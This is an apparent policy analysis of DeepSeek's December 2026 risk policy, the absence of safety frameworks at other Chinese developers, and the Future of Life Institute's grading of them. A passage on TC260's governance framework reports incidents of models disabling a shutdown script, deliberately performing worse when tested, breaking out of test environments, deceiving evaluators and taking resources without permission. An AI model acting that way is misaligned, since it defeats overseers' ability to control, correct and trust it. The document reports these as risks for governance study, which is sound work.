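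American developers have recently intervened earlier. Yicai reports that OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had paused training internal models to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed the first training phase of its next model from November to January. All the measures that Phoenix lists for DeepSeek concern an existing model that is up for release. If DeepSeek's full policy allows the committee to halt training, the summary or its press coverage has left out one of the most important provisions.

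On outside review, DeepSeek's practice may be ahead of its policy. The reported rule is only that the committee may invite external experts when necessary. But DeepSeek had already commissioned an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), dated 26 November, a week before the policy appeared. The evaluators chose the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek had no say in the findings, and the two sides had fixed the fee in advance, regardless of the outcome.

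These are good terms for a paid evaluation, though Concordia AI still has an interest in being hired again. The assessment probably came too late to help outsiders judge the model at launch. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 came out on 17 October, so "0813" probably refers to 13 August, fifteen weeks before the assessment appeared. A rule requiring such an assessment before the release of every L2 and L3 model would be much more useful than this one commission.

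The policy is weakest on publication. DeepSeek has to document the safety margin of an L3 model internally, but the press accounts mention no duty to publish the result or even the tier. An internal record is still useful, because employees who must write down their reasons are likely to take more care, and an investigator could later demand to see it. But outsiders would have to take the conclusion on trust. METR (2025) included among the necessary elements of a sample framework for developers independent external assessments, deadlines for reporting serious incidents, and published summaries of both the framework and the reports on individual models.

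DeepSeek's ability to change the policy silently depends partly on its website. The document is dated December 2026, and DeepSeek wants the framework to be able to evolve, which is reasonable in such a fast-moving field. The press accounts mention no promise to announce changes. METR's sample framework includes a review at least once a year and after any material change. California's 2025 law SB 53 went further by giving large developers thirty days to publish a material change to their frameworks, with a justification. In a later version of its sample, METR (2025) marked the clauses that derive from this law.

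An assessor can catch unannounced changes to DeepSeek's published policy summary by saving a dated copy and comparing it with the live page before each new assessment. But DeepSeek could change a red line in its internal version without updating the summary, and this comparison would miss it.

### Thresholds that move with competitors

DeepSeek defines its tiers by what other developers have released, and so a model can change tier without changing at all.

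Suppose that on a cyber test scored out of 100, the strongest open-weight model scores 50 and the leading closed model scores 80. DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 60, which makes it L2, so DeepSeek has to carry out a red-line analysis and the committee has to approve the release of the weights. If DeepSeek waits six months and a rival releases an open model that scores 65 in the meantime, DeepSeek's model becomes L1, even though it still scores 60 and can do the same damage. DeepSeek can then release the weights once the model has passed the ordinary safety assessment.

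A serious argument supports this rule. An attacker who can already download a model that scores 65 gains little from one that scores 60. If DeepSeek held its model back, it would lose users, and researchers would lose a tool, with almost no safety benefit. METR's sample framework has a similar exception. Its strict protections for unreleased weights apply only if a model is at least as capable as some open-weight model already on the market.

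The argument depends on the two models being close substitutes, but DeepSeek's might be much cheaper to run, or better at parts of an attack that the test doesn't measure. The argument also depends on the rival's judgement. If the rival carelessly released a model that is beyond DeepSeek's own red line, DeepSeek can release another that is about as dangerous without ever comparing it to that line. A red-line analysis at every tier would solve this problem with little extra work, since DeepSeek already has to test all its open releases.

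The border between L2 and L3 moves in the same way. If the leading closed model improves from 80 to 95, a DeepSeek model that scores 85 drops from L3 to L2. The argument about substitutes fails here, because the closed model runs behind filters and its developer can ban customers who misuse it. Its progress therefore doesn't make an open release at 85 any safer. The effect is smaller than at the lower border, because DeepSeek has to do a red-line analysis at both L2 and L3.

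This border is also hard to apply in practice, because OpenAI and Anthropic give their most capable hacking models only to registered organisations. If DeepSeek can't run its own tests on those models, it has to either rely on scores its competitors choose to publish or compare its model with the weaker versions open to everyone, and that choice could determine the model's tier.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also took competitors into account. It allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI had to acknowledge the change publicly. DeepSeek's tiers adjust automatically, with no announcement required. Moonshot's principle on cyber capability also moves with the frontier. If DeepSeek and Moonshot both follow such rules, each open release by one can raise the level below which the other faces the least scrutiny.

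### Does European compliance explain the four risks?

The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
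- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

DeepSeek's four are almost identical. An obvious explanation is that DeepSeek wrote the policy to comply with these duties, since it offers its models in Europe, where the Commission gained powers to enforce them in August 2026.

The overlap in subjects is weak evidence by itself, because nearly every framework covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the Future of Life Institute noted in 2026 that Google DeepMind had added manipulation and misalignment to its own. The similar wording is stronger evidence. The code defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and Yicai's paraphrase of DeepSeek's definition has the same three verbs in the same order. ITHome reports that DeepSeek's policy concerns risks from "high-impact" dual-use capabilities, and the AI Act defines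 systemic risk in terms of "high-impact capabilities". Both the code and DeepSeek also separate a model's capabilities from its propensities and the resources available to it.

The form of the documents also fits the code, which provides for a public summary of a developer's framework and for external evaluation. Within eight days, DeepSeek had published a document called a summary and Concordia AI had published one called a systemic risk assessment.

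Other features don't fit. DeepSeek leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, an odd omission for a company working through the European list. Its tiers also may not meet the code's requirements on thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares the code with American frameworks, Measure 4.1 requires clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk. A comparison with competitors shows how capable a model is, but not how much risk is acceptable. That limit has to come from the red lines, which nobody outside DeepSeek has described. No Chinese company was among the code's first signatories in August 2025, and none of the press accounts mentions Europe as a reason for the policy.

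Chinese sources could explain much of what European sources don't in DeepSeek's policy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent update, from February, to the risk analyses that Shanghai AI Lab began in 2025. The first study paired biological with chemical risks and used red lines as limits. DeepSeek's policy also pairs these risks and uses the term "red lines". An article on Sina Finance states that DeepSeek drew on version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. The site labels the article as AI-generated, so it isn't conclusive, but the claim is plausible because DeepSeek was working with Concordia AI at the time.

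The ethics committee also has a domestic precedent. China's 2023 trial measures on ethics review in science and technology require such committees to have at least seven members, the same minimum as DeepSeek's. The company also had domestic reasons to take loss of control seriously. According to Arab 48, Chinese standards officials warned in a September 2026 safety governance framework that models might obtain permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their capabilities.

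European compliance therefore explains at most part of the match. The shared definitions suggest that DeepSeek's drafters used the European code or a text that had borrowed from it, possibly the Shanghai framework. Borrowing definitions doesn't show that the company intends to comply with the law they come from. A statement from DeepSeek or the Commission that the company had submitted its framework in Brussels would be better evidence, as would a full version of the policy that followed the code's measures one by one.

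### Signs that DeepSeek is applying the policy

Journalists reacted first. *Craintes sur l'IA*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, called the policy a real change for a company that had released nearly all its large models openly. It also noted that Beijing had earlier accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI to push Chinese companies out of the race. Yicai was more cautious and questioned whether companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

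Clubic's headline, that DeepSeek will limit open source, overstates the policy. DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights, which it believes help research, transparency and society's defences, and said it aims to manage the risks while preserving those benefits. It can still release an L3 model's weights if the committee finds the margin sufficient. The policy is therefore consistent with either a year of open releases or a year with none.

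The next model card will be more informative. If DeepSeek is applying the policy, it must already know the model's tier in each of the four areas, and it could publish those tiers with almost no extra work. A stronger sign would be a dated evaluation, run without filters and made available before the weights, that names the reference models.

The most convincing evidence would be a decision that put the company at a disadvantage. For example, DeepSeek might launch a model on its own service but withhold the weights, and name the risk area and test result that led to the decision. The explanation is essential because companies can also withhold weights for commercial reasons, as Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max showed. A delayed release would also count if DeepSeek stated what had to improve and later showed that it had.

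Outsiders can check one part without the company's help. Once DeepSeek releases a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can compare it on public cyber tests with the strongest open model available on the release date. If DeepSeek's model scores higher, it should have been at least L2 for cyberattacks, and the company should be able to confirm that it did a red-line analysis and that the committee approved the release. An assessor can then ask DeepSeek for the date of the approval.

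## Why most Chinese developers have published no framework

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba do not appear to have explained publicly why they had no safety framework in mid-2026. They describe their safety work in more general terms. According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, DeepSeek recommends limiting what AI agents may do and having a human approve significant operations, while Alibaba lists principles such as reliability and human oversight. Tencent has an AI safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations, but it is probably a scheme for managing ordinary AI products rather than a frontier safety framework, since Mint mentions no thresholds.

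The closest explanation from inside the industry is second-hand. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) relays what unnamed people at Chinese labs and close to regulators said around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Many of them wanted Washington to lift sanctions on Chinese companies, so some of their explanations are also lobbying. Explanations from other sources are outsiders' inferences from how the companies behave.

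### Regulation in place of voluntary policy

Chinese developers have to satisfy a regulator before they launch. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice this covers nearly any public chatbot. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* lists the main parts of a filing:

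- a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages, covering the sources of the training data and the company's security measures
- a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords in 31 categories of risk, such as political sensitivity, violence and discrimination
- tests on a bank of 20,000 to 70,000 questions, to check that the model answers acceptably, refuses what it should, and doesn't refuse ordinary requests

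The review typically takes two to five months. A company whose application fails may have to start again, which can delay the launch by up to a year. The CAC periodically publishes the names of approved services. There are now more than 6,000 filings, including 67 from Alibaba and three from DeepSeek.

The national standard for the security assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. The T marks it as a recommended standard, so it isn't legally binding in itself, but it is close to compulsory for anyone who wants to sell a chatbot in China. Officials need something to judge a filing against, and the 31 categories are the standard's list of risks, so a company that ignored the standard would submit a report without the contents that reviewers look for. Many local governments also give subsidies or cheap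 computing power only to companies that have filed.

Regulators act against companies that skip these steps. According to Mondaq's legal review *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, regulators in 2025 mainly penalized companies that had failed to control content or register their services. One national campaign targeted unfiled models. By June, websites and AI platforms in Shanghai had removed more than 820,000 pieces of unlawful content and 2,700 AI agents under the regulator's direction. Shanghai officials also summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a companion app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar material.

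Developers must also report problems to the state. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) cites Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures, under which a provider that finds illegal content or misuse must promptly stop generating the content, fix the problem and inform the authorities. Under a September 2025 practice guide, which Mondaq summarises, providers should immediately report a serious incident, such as a large data leak, if it happens five times within 24 hours or affects more than 10,000 users.

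These duties make regulation a plausible explanation for the missing frameworks. Chinese companies already send officials a great deal of safety information, and publishing another document for outsiders would not help them launch.

However, filing deals mostly with other dangers. ChinaTalk found that CAC rules and enforcement rarely emphasise weapons of mass destruction or misaligned models, and that regulators have hardly reacted when leading Chinese companies score badly on tests of such risks. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national or local rule in China on what a developer must do about a risk it has identified, only a voluntary standard on risk management and some policy guidance. The filing duty also applies only to services for the public, so a model that only the company's own staff use doesn't trigger it.

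China also appears to have no body responsible for testing frontier models before release. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the China AI Safety and Development Association was not set up to do this. Shanghai AI Lab has the technical skill, but Triolo (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*) saw little public evidence that it has the legal power to demand early access to another developer's model.

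Chinese officials do know about these risks. The committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September, under the guidance of the CAC. The preface warns that AI systems are beginning to improve themselves at an accelerating pace, possibly beyond what people can predict or control. The framework's warning about models that deceive evaluators or take resources without permission refers to reports of three kinds of incident:

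- models that disabled a shutdown script so that they could finish a task
- models that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse
- models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores

TC260 also acknowledges that developers of open models can lose control of their safeguards.

A developer could take most of the risk section of a safety framework from this document. Its risk grades take into account how intelligent a system is, and where and how widely people use it. But the document is guidance, and it creates no legal duty to test for deception or to withhold a model that reaches a certain level of capability. The committee says it aims to study guidelines on catastrophic risks that people can agree on, so binding rules are presumably some way off.

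A draft on AI ethics that the industry ministry and other departments issued in August 2025 may come closest to a capability rule. According to Mondaq, it would require a second review, by experts, for certain systems, including highly autonomous decision-making systems. But the type of research triggers that review, so a more capable model of the same type would face the same requirement.

Regulation therefore explains why nobody in China has required Z.ai or Alibaba to write a framework. But the existing rules are not a substitute for one, so the companies may still need it.

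### Safety as a compliance task

Graylin reported in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as regulatory compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, and loss of control over AI systems is largely absent from the labs' priorities. His account suggests that labs take their list of risks from regulators, and so have little reason to write policies on risks for which regulators don't enforce rules.

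The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute reached a similar view. They attributed the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to the Chinese regulatory environment, and described leaving the dangers of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". Their judgment of passivity isn't independent evidence of why the frameworks are missing, because they relied mainly on published documents and the missing frameworks were part of their evidence. Graylin's conversations don't have this problem, but they reflect a small, unnamed group.

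The companies also do more than the rules require. Z.ai has said publicly that it uses the technology company NetEase to assess dangerous capabilities before deployment, according to ChinaTalk. The Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai and Alibaba with having dedicated safety teams. In autumn 2026, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba restricted their models' hacking skills, though no filing rule is known to have required it. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals* linked the recent increase in Chinese safety disclosures to growing global concern about "rogue AI".

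Triolo attended the same conference as Graylin and came away more optimistic. He saw a growing network of institutes, standards bodies and developers that are coming to treat safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's life. His best example was a talk by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. The two accounts are compatible because Triolo's evidence is mostly about research institutes, while Graylin's is mostly about companies under commercial pressure. Graylin's description probably fits the companies well up to July 2026, but it has become less accurate since.

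### Money, staff and chips

Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe, because a lab short of computing power will put training models and serving customers ahead of testing. They argued that Washington would increase the supply of chips if it truly cared about safety.

Chinese developers do face a shortage of advanced chips. According to Graylin and colleagues, practitioners say Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Frontier developers still relied largely on advanced Nvidia hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad, and their engineers lost time adapting models to Chinese chips. TC260 lists foreign export controls among the security risks of AI because they can cut off supplies.

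But the people making this argument want the controls relaxed, and Graylin gives no figures for how much testing any lab has dropped. He also says that the shortage is no longer a crisis and that Chinese labs now manage it. Z.ai had enough computing power to run GLM-5.3 through more than 2,300 hacking tasks, but it had no rule for what to do about a high score. Writing such a rule takes almost no computing power.

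Wealth is also not a good predictor of which developers have a framework. Alibaba makes its own AI chips and is aiming for 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, according to The Business Times. DeepSeek, which is far smaller, published its policy first.

A shortage of money or staff could still explain why a company's tests are few or shallow. The most demanding tests are human uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it assessed had run one on the flagship model under review. Those companies included Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is not surprising that Z.ai had not run one either. But a company needs no trials to write a framework that sets thresholds and names a decision-maker.

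### Models behind the frontier

A company might reasonably see little point in planning for catastrophic misuse of a model that is weaker than those already available. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, put the best closed American models a step ahead of their Chinese competitors in March 2026, although the gap had narrowed sharply the year before. Transformer's doubts about how dangerous DeepSeek's V3.2 could be also fit this explanation.

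DeepSeek's own policy follows similar reasoning, since its lightest requirements are for models weaker than the best open model. The timing also fits, since Chinese developers began to announce restrictions on hacking in the second half of 2026, as their models came close to the American ones.

None of the evidence above shows a company saying that it has no framework because its models are behind. The closest statement is about one model, Qwen4-Max. Alibaba reported that its internal evaluations found no evidence that the model could significantly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*. "Significantly" implies some threshold, which Alibaba hasn't published.

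Alibaba also advertises Qwen4-Max as a rival to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Business Times, the company claimed that the model outperformed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks. A model can be excellent at coding and poor at biology, so the two claims don't contradict each other. But they make it harder to argue that Alibaba is too far behind to need a framework. Z.ai's vulnerability-finding scores for GLM-5.3 put it in a similar position.

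A developer whose models trail the leading ones still can't know how close they are to being dangerous without the tests that a framework requires. Naver and G42 have both published frameworks, though neither leads the field. Z.ai promised one at Seoul in 2024, when its models were much further behind than they are now. Being behind may well have made frameworks seem less urgent in 2024 and 2025, but it became a much weaker excuse during 2026.

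### Open weights and competition

A serious framework may one day require a company to keep a model's weights private, and many Chinese developers would then lose their main way of attracting users. The USCC paper describes a strategy of permissive licences and steep discounts, which has sped up the spread of Chinese AI abroad. Graylin and colleagues found that text-based AI services earn little within China, so growth increasingly depends on foreign customers. A developer that delays a release while a competitor goes ahead could lose those customers.

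Lab leaders told Graylin that openness was mainly a commercial choice, that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and that Alibaba's more closed approach was a business decision. They did not say that openness was their reason for having no framework, which is an inference by outsiders. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* attributes DeepSeek's weak protections to a Communist Party drive for speed and influence. The lab leaders' commercial explanation is simpler than this claim about motive.

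A company can, however, release weights and still have a framework, as Meta has done. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Meta's framework requires the safeguards on open releases to withstand attackers who retrain the model. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, so a framework would have added little burden for that model, but it published none.

Competition is a convincing reason to avoid strict limits, but a less convincing reason to publish nothing. American companies face competition too, yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all kept their frameworks when they loosened their promises to pause. Some made those promises depend on what competitors do, according to the Future of Life Institute. A Chinese company worried about its rivals could also publish a framework with such conditions, as DeepSeek did when it tied its tiers to other developers' models.

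### The political and commercial risks of disclosure

A company that publishes evidence of its model's dangers gives foreign governments something to use against it, and DeepSeek has particular reason to worry. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products that use its technology, according to Infostart's *Csúnyán odavágott Kínának az USA AI-ügyben, nem is maradt el a válasz* (2026). The order doesn't affect private American users. World Journal's *中國AI模型DeepSeek問世1年 各國政府監管措施一覽*, a Reuters list, includes earlier bans on government use in Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic, and a letter in which nine members of Congress urged the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to its list of companies that allegedly help the Chinese military.

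Publishing a framework could also cause a company problems at home. After Beijing's accusation against Anthropic, which Clubic reported, a Chinese company that issued similar warnings about its own models might have seemed out of step with the government. It might also have drawn attention from officials who were considering export controls on advanced models. However, at the Shanghai conference in July, Xi Jinping spoke about keeping AI safe and controllable, which makes the subject easier for a company to raise.

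These risks are plausible, but the evidence that they influenced any developer's decision is circumstantial. The closest evidence is a South China Morning Post report that Chinese companies keep their evaluation findings private, but the report gives no reason.

DeepSeek has not protected itself by staying silent either. The governments on World Journal's list mostly cited privacy, data storage and security, and none cited a safety test that DeepSeek had published. Transformer argued that the company's silence strengthens the case for chip controls, because outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek acts responsibly. If DeepSeek's managers agreed, they had a commercial reason to say more.

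An Italian case shows that DeepSeek will disclose a weakness when a regulator insists. Italy's competition authority objected that the company gave users too little warning about false answers. The authority closed its investigation in December 2025 after DeepSeek agreed to display permanent warnings in Italian and work on reducing the errors, according to Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Admitting that a chatbot makes mistakes is much less sensitive than admitting that it can help with a cyberattack, but DeepSeek also published its risk policy about six weeks after the American order, when its political position abroad had worsened.

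Publishing a framework is also less risky than publishing a test result, because a company can state what it would do with a dangerous model without admitting that it has one. Fear of disclosure therefore explains unpublished test results better than it explains the lack of a published framework.

### Comparing developers under different rules

Comparing Mistral with the Chinese developers helps separate some of these causes. The French company signed the Seoul commitments but, like Z.ai, had no published framework in June 2026. It doesn't depend on Chinese filing for its home market, American chip controls don't restrict it, and it doesn't need to worry about Beijing's reaction. But like the Chinese companies, it releases many of its models openly and trails the leading American developers.

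Its leaders' attitude may matter as much. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that the leaders consistently downplay, and sometimes dismiss, the risks of frontier AI. European rules had not forced it to publish a framework by then. The code of practice reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is voluntary, and its provisions on safety frameworks apply only to models that pose systemic risks.

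The table sets Mistral beside the three Chinese companies and Meta.

| Developer | Published framework | Chinese filing rules at home | American chip controls | Weights of main models | Home rules on publishing a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Summary, December 2026 | Yes | Yes | Public | No known duty |
| Z.ai | None as of June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Public | No known duty |
| Alibaba | None as of June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Flagship withheld, smaller models public | No known duty |
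| Mistral | None as of June 2026 | No | No | Many public | Voluntary EU code |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Some public | State laws |

No single column in the table separates the companies that have a framework from those that don't. One French company has no framework either, so a developer can lack one without facing Chinese conditions, though those conditions may still matter in China.

The last column is important because publication is no longer voluntary for the large American developers, so it is out of date to contrast them with Chinese companies that only do what the law requires. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write a framework, follow it, and publish it conspicuously on their websites. The Future of Life Institute identifies matching provisions in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also requires independent audits. Some of these laws had not yet taken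 effect in mid-2026.

These laws don't explain why American companies began to publish. OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025, both before California passed SB 53 that September, and Anthropic's first policy is older. But the laws make it harder to withdraw a framework, and they have already changed what companies write. By March 2026, Anthropic had a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its voluntary policy.

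*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that China should adopt binding rules at least as strong as SB 53, partly to make its calls for international cooperation more credible. If Graylin is right that Chinese labs do what regulators require, such rules would also be the quickest way to get them to publish frameworks.

DeepSeek published a framework under the same filing rules, chip controls, commercial pressures and political risks as its competitors, so none of these makes a framework impossible. It is much harder to say why DeepSeek changed its mind. Framework 3.0 appeared in September 2026, SemiAnalysis's critical count of safety disclosures and the American order in October, and Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro in November. DeepSeek's models were also getting stronger, and it may have been thinking about European law. With so many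 possible causes within three months, the date of the policy isn't enough to tell which of them mattered.

The best explanation is that no authority required a framework, and companies that treated safety as a matter of compliance saw little to gain from voluntarily accepting limits that their competitors had not. Until about 2026, their weaker models also made it easier to justify having no framework. Shortages and political risk may have kept test results sparse or private, but they explain much less about the lack of frameworks.

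What Z.ai and Alibaba do next will help to test this. If they held back mainly for fear of losing ground to competitors, DeepSeek's example has reduced that fear, and they should be more willing to publish their own policies in 2027. If they were waiting for a regulator, the example should make little difference, and they will publish when Chinese law or a large foreign market requires it.

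## Grading a company that does not answer the questionnaire

The most direct way to learn about a company's unpublished safety work is to ask. The Future of Life Institute does this for its AI Safety Index, which it issues about twice a year. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, it emailed a survey to nine companies on 20 April. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) listed the four that didn't: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. The institute graded all nine anyway, which makes it possible to estimate how much answering the survey affects a company's grade.

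### How the institute arrives at a grade

The institute chose the companies mainly from a ranking of models on Arena, a website where users vote on rival answers. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of that ranking, dated 11 April, but the institute kept the company in for one more edition because of its sustained investment in advanced research. DeepSeek released V4 soon afterwards, in time for the reviewers to grade it.

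The index has 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): which dangers a company tested its flagship model for, and whether outsiders tested it too
- Current Harms (9): benchmark scores, privacy, known incidents and military use
- Safety Frameworks (4): how well a company's framework identifies, measures, treats and governs risk
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
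- Governance and Accountability (4): a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers
- Information Sharing (10): openness about models and incidents, participation in voluntary schemes, and conduct towards regulation

Staff put the evidence on each indicator into grading sheets, with a column for each company. On 3 June they stopped collecting evidence and sent the sheets to seven outside reviewers, most of them professors of computer science or AI governance. The panel included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each reviewer graded only the domains in their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Reviewers compared companies with written descriptions of each letter grade instead of ranking them against each other.

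Each letter has a number, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores. If four of five reviewers give a company's risk assessment an F and the fifth gives it a D, which is worth 1.0, the average is 0.2. The institute would print an F for that domain but use 0.2 in the overall average. Companies near the bottom of the table can therefore have the same letters but different scores.

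### What Z.ai disclosed

The institute says the survey has 35 questions, but the survey's introduction gives the number as 34. Of those 34, 16 are on whistleblowing, six on external testing, three on the internal use of models, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Companies may skip any question, and the institute publishes all the answers.

Z.ai's most informative answers were these:

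- It had published no official safety framework "yet".
- It had commissioned no independent organisation to test its flagship model for dangerous capabilities before release.
- It had released the same version of the model that went through its final safety evaluations.
- Its safety team, called the Safety Center, had more than ten technical staff. They worked on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks.
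- It had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence controllable and safe. It hadn't published the plan because the field was changing rapidly and the solutions were still uncertain.
- A written policy required it to notify a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk, even if it never released the model.
- It could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and could quickly restrict what a model does. It had tested both abilities in the past year.
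- It had held a live emergency drill in the past year. It also had a written response plan, a named incident commander, a duty roster covering day and night, and contacts in government agencies whom it could reach within 24 hours.

Without the survey, the institute would have had much less information about Z.ai. It found no details of any dangerous-capability evaluation in the company's public material on GLM-5, the model under review.

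The first answer settles the conflict between the institute's earlier and later accounts of Z.ai's framework in favour of the later one.

The answer about external testing can be consistent with Z.ai's statement that it uses NetEase to assess dangerous capabilities, because the institute asked only about organisations with no financial or governance ties to the developer. A paid contractor would probably not qualify. The survey form still listed GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's flagship, an apparent holdover from the previous edition, but the institute applied the answer to GLM-5.

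The policy on notifying a regulator depends on a limit for unacceptable risk. If Z.ai has written down such a limit, it already has part of a framework that it could publish. If it hasn't, its staff would have to decide what counts as unacceptable after seeing the test results, which would make the duty to notify easy to avoid.

A company can take part in the survey without answering all of it. Z.ai reported that its whistleblowing arrangements hadn't changed since the previous year, which let it skip the rest of that section, as Google DeepMind also did. Z.ai also answered "no" on external testing, which let it skip the follow-up questions. Together these two answers removed about 20 of the 34 questions. An assessor comparing companies should therefore check which questions each one answered as well as whether it returned the form.

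### Filling the gaps for Alibaba and DeepSeek

The institute's staff relied on desk research for the companies that didn't answer, and it also supplied most of the evidence on those that did. They read model documentation, research papers, policies, blog posts and interviews with company leaders. For the Current Harms domain, they used scores on outside benchmarks, including two from Stanford and a set from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

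The institute found little for its sheets on dangerous capabilities. It looked for tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation. For DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, staff entered "not mentioned" in every area. Z.ai had published a score of 43.2% for GLM-5 on the CyberGym benchmark, but staff noted that the score was unrelated to risk assessment.

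Journalists reported facts that companies had not disclosed. This helps an assessor, but it can bias the evidence against a silent company, because reporters are more likely to write about a failure than about a routine safety test that went well. A company that answers the survey can report its routine safety work itself.

Some gaps needed specialist help:

- SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, supplied the indicators for the Safety Frameworks domain and shared its underlying evidence.
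- AILabWatch, a website that tracks AI companies, had a list of their technical safety research. Its last update was in September 2025, so the institute's staff added later papers and work by companies that the website didn't cover.
- The AI Whistleblower Initiative supported the research on whistleblowing policies.

Reviewers also received a briefing on Chinese law that sorted rules by legal force, from binding national measures to drafts and policy guidance. The institute said a fair comparison is difficult because it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises, which are common in America, or to follow draft laws and standards, common in China. It left that judgment to the reviewers.

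By looking at Chinese institutions, staff also found evidence that a search for voluntary policies would have missed. They recorded that DeepSeek had helped draft the national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI, and that Alibaba had helped draft the compulsory standard on labelling AI-generated content. Both companies therefore work with regulators on safety rules, though staff noted that the standard DeepSeek worked on doesn't mention frontier risks.

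Reviewers given the same sheet interpreted an empty entry differently. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies. The method has no rule for such cases, so the grade of a company that does not answer depends partly on which reviewers it gets.

### What answering was worth

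The table gives the grades from summer 2026, with those from the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition in brackets.

| | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the 2026 survey | Yes | No | No |
| Risk Assessment | F (D+) | F (D) | F (D) |
| Current Harms | C- (D) | C- (D+) | D- (D+) |
| Safety Frameworks | D- (D-) | D- (F) | F (F) |
| Existential Safety | F (F) | F (F) | F (F) |
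| Governance and Accountability | F (D) | D- (D+) | F (D) |
| Information Sharing | D (C-) | D (D+) | D- (C-) |
| Overall score | 0.88 (1.12) | 0.87 (0.98) | 0.47 (1.02) |
| Overall grade | D- (D) | D- (D-) | F (D) |

Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them changed a D to a D+, the overall score would move by the same amount. The two companies have the same letter grade in five domains, and Alibaba has the higher grade in the sixth, Governance and Accountability.

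Averaging the letter grades on the Future of Life Institute's one-page scorecard gives Alibaba 0.68, Z.ai 0.57 and DeepSeek 0.23, which reverses the official order of Alibaba and Z.ai. The official totals are higher, presumably because some of the Fs stand for averages above zero. xAI received an overall F with a score of 0.65, so an F can cover a wide range of scores. These figures are not enough to conclude that either Alibaba or Z.ai is safer than the other.

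Z.ai gained so little from its answers partly because the candid ones described gaps. The sheet on external testing lists a definite "no" for Z.ai and "no public mention" for Alibaba and DeepSeek, yet all three received an F for risk assessment. Z.ai's answer is more useful to readers because it tells them there were no undisclosed tests, but the company's grade doesn't reflect that.

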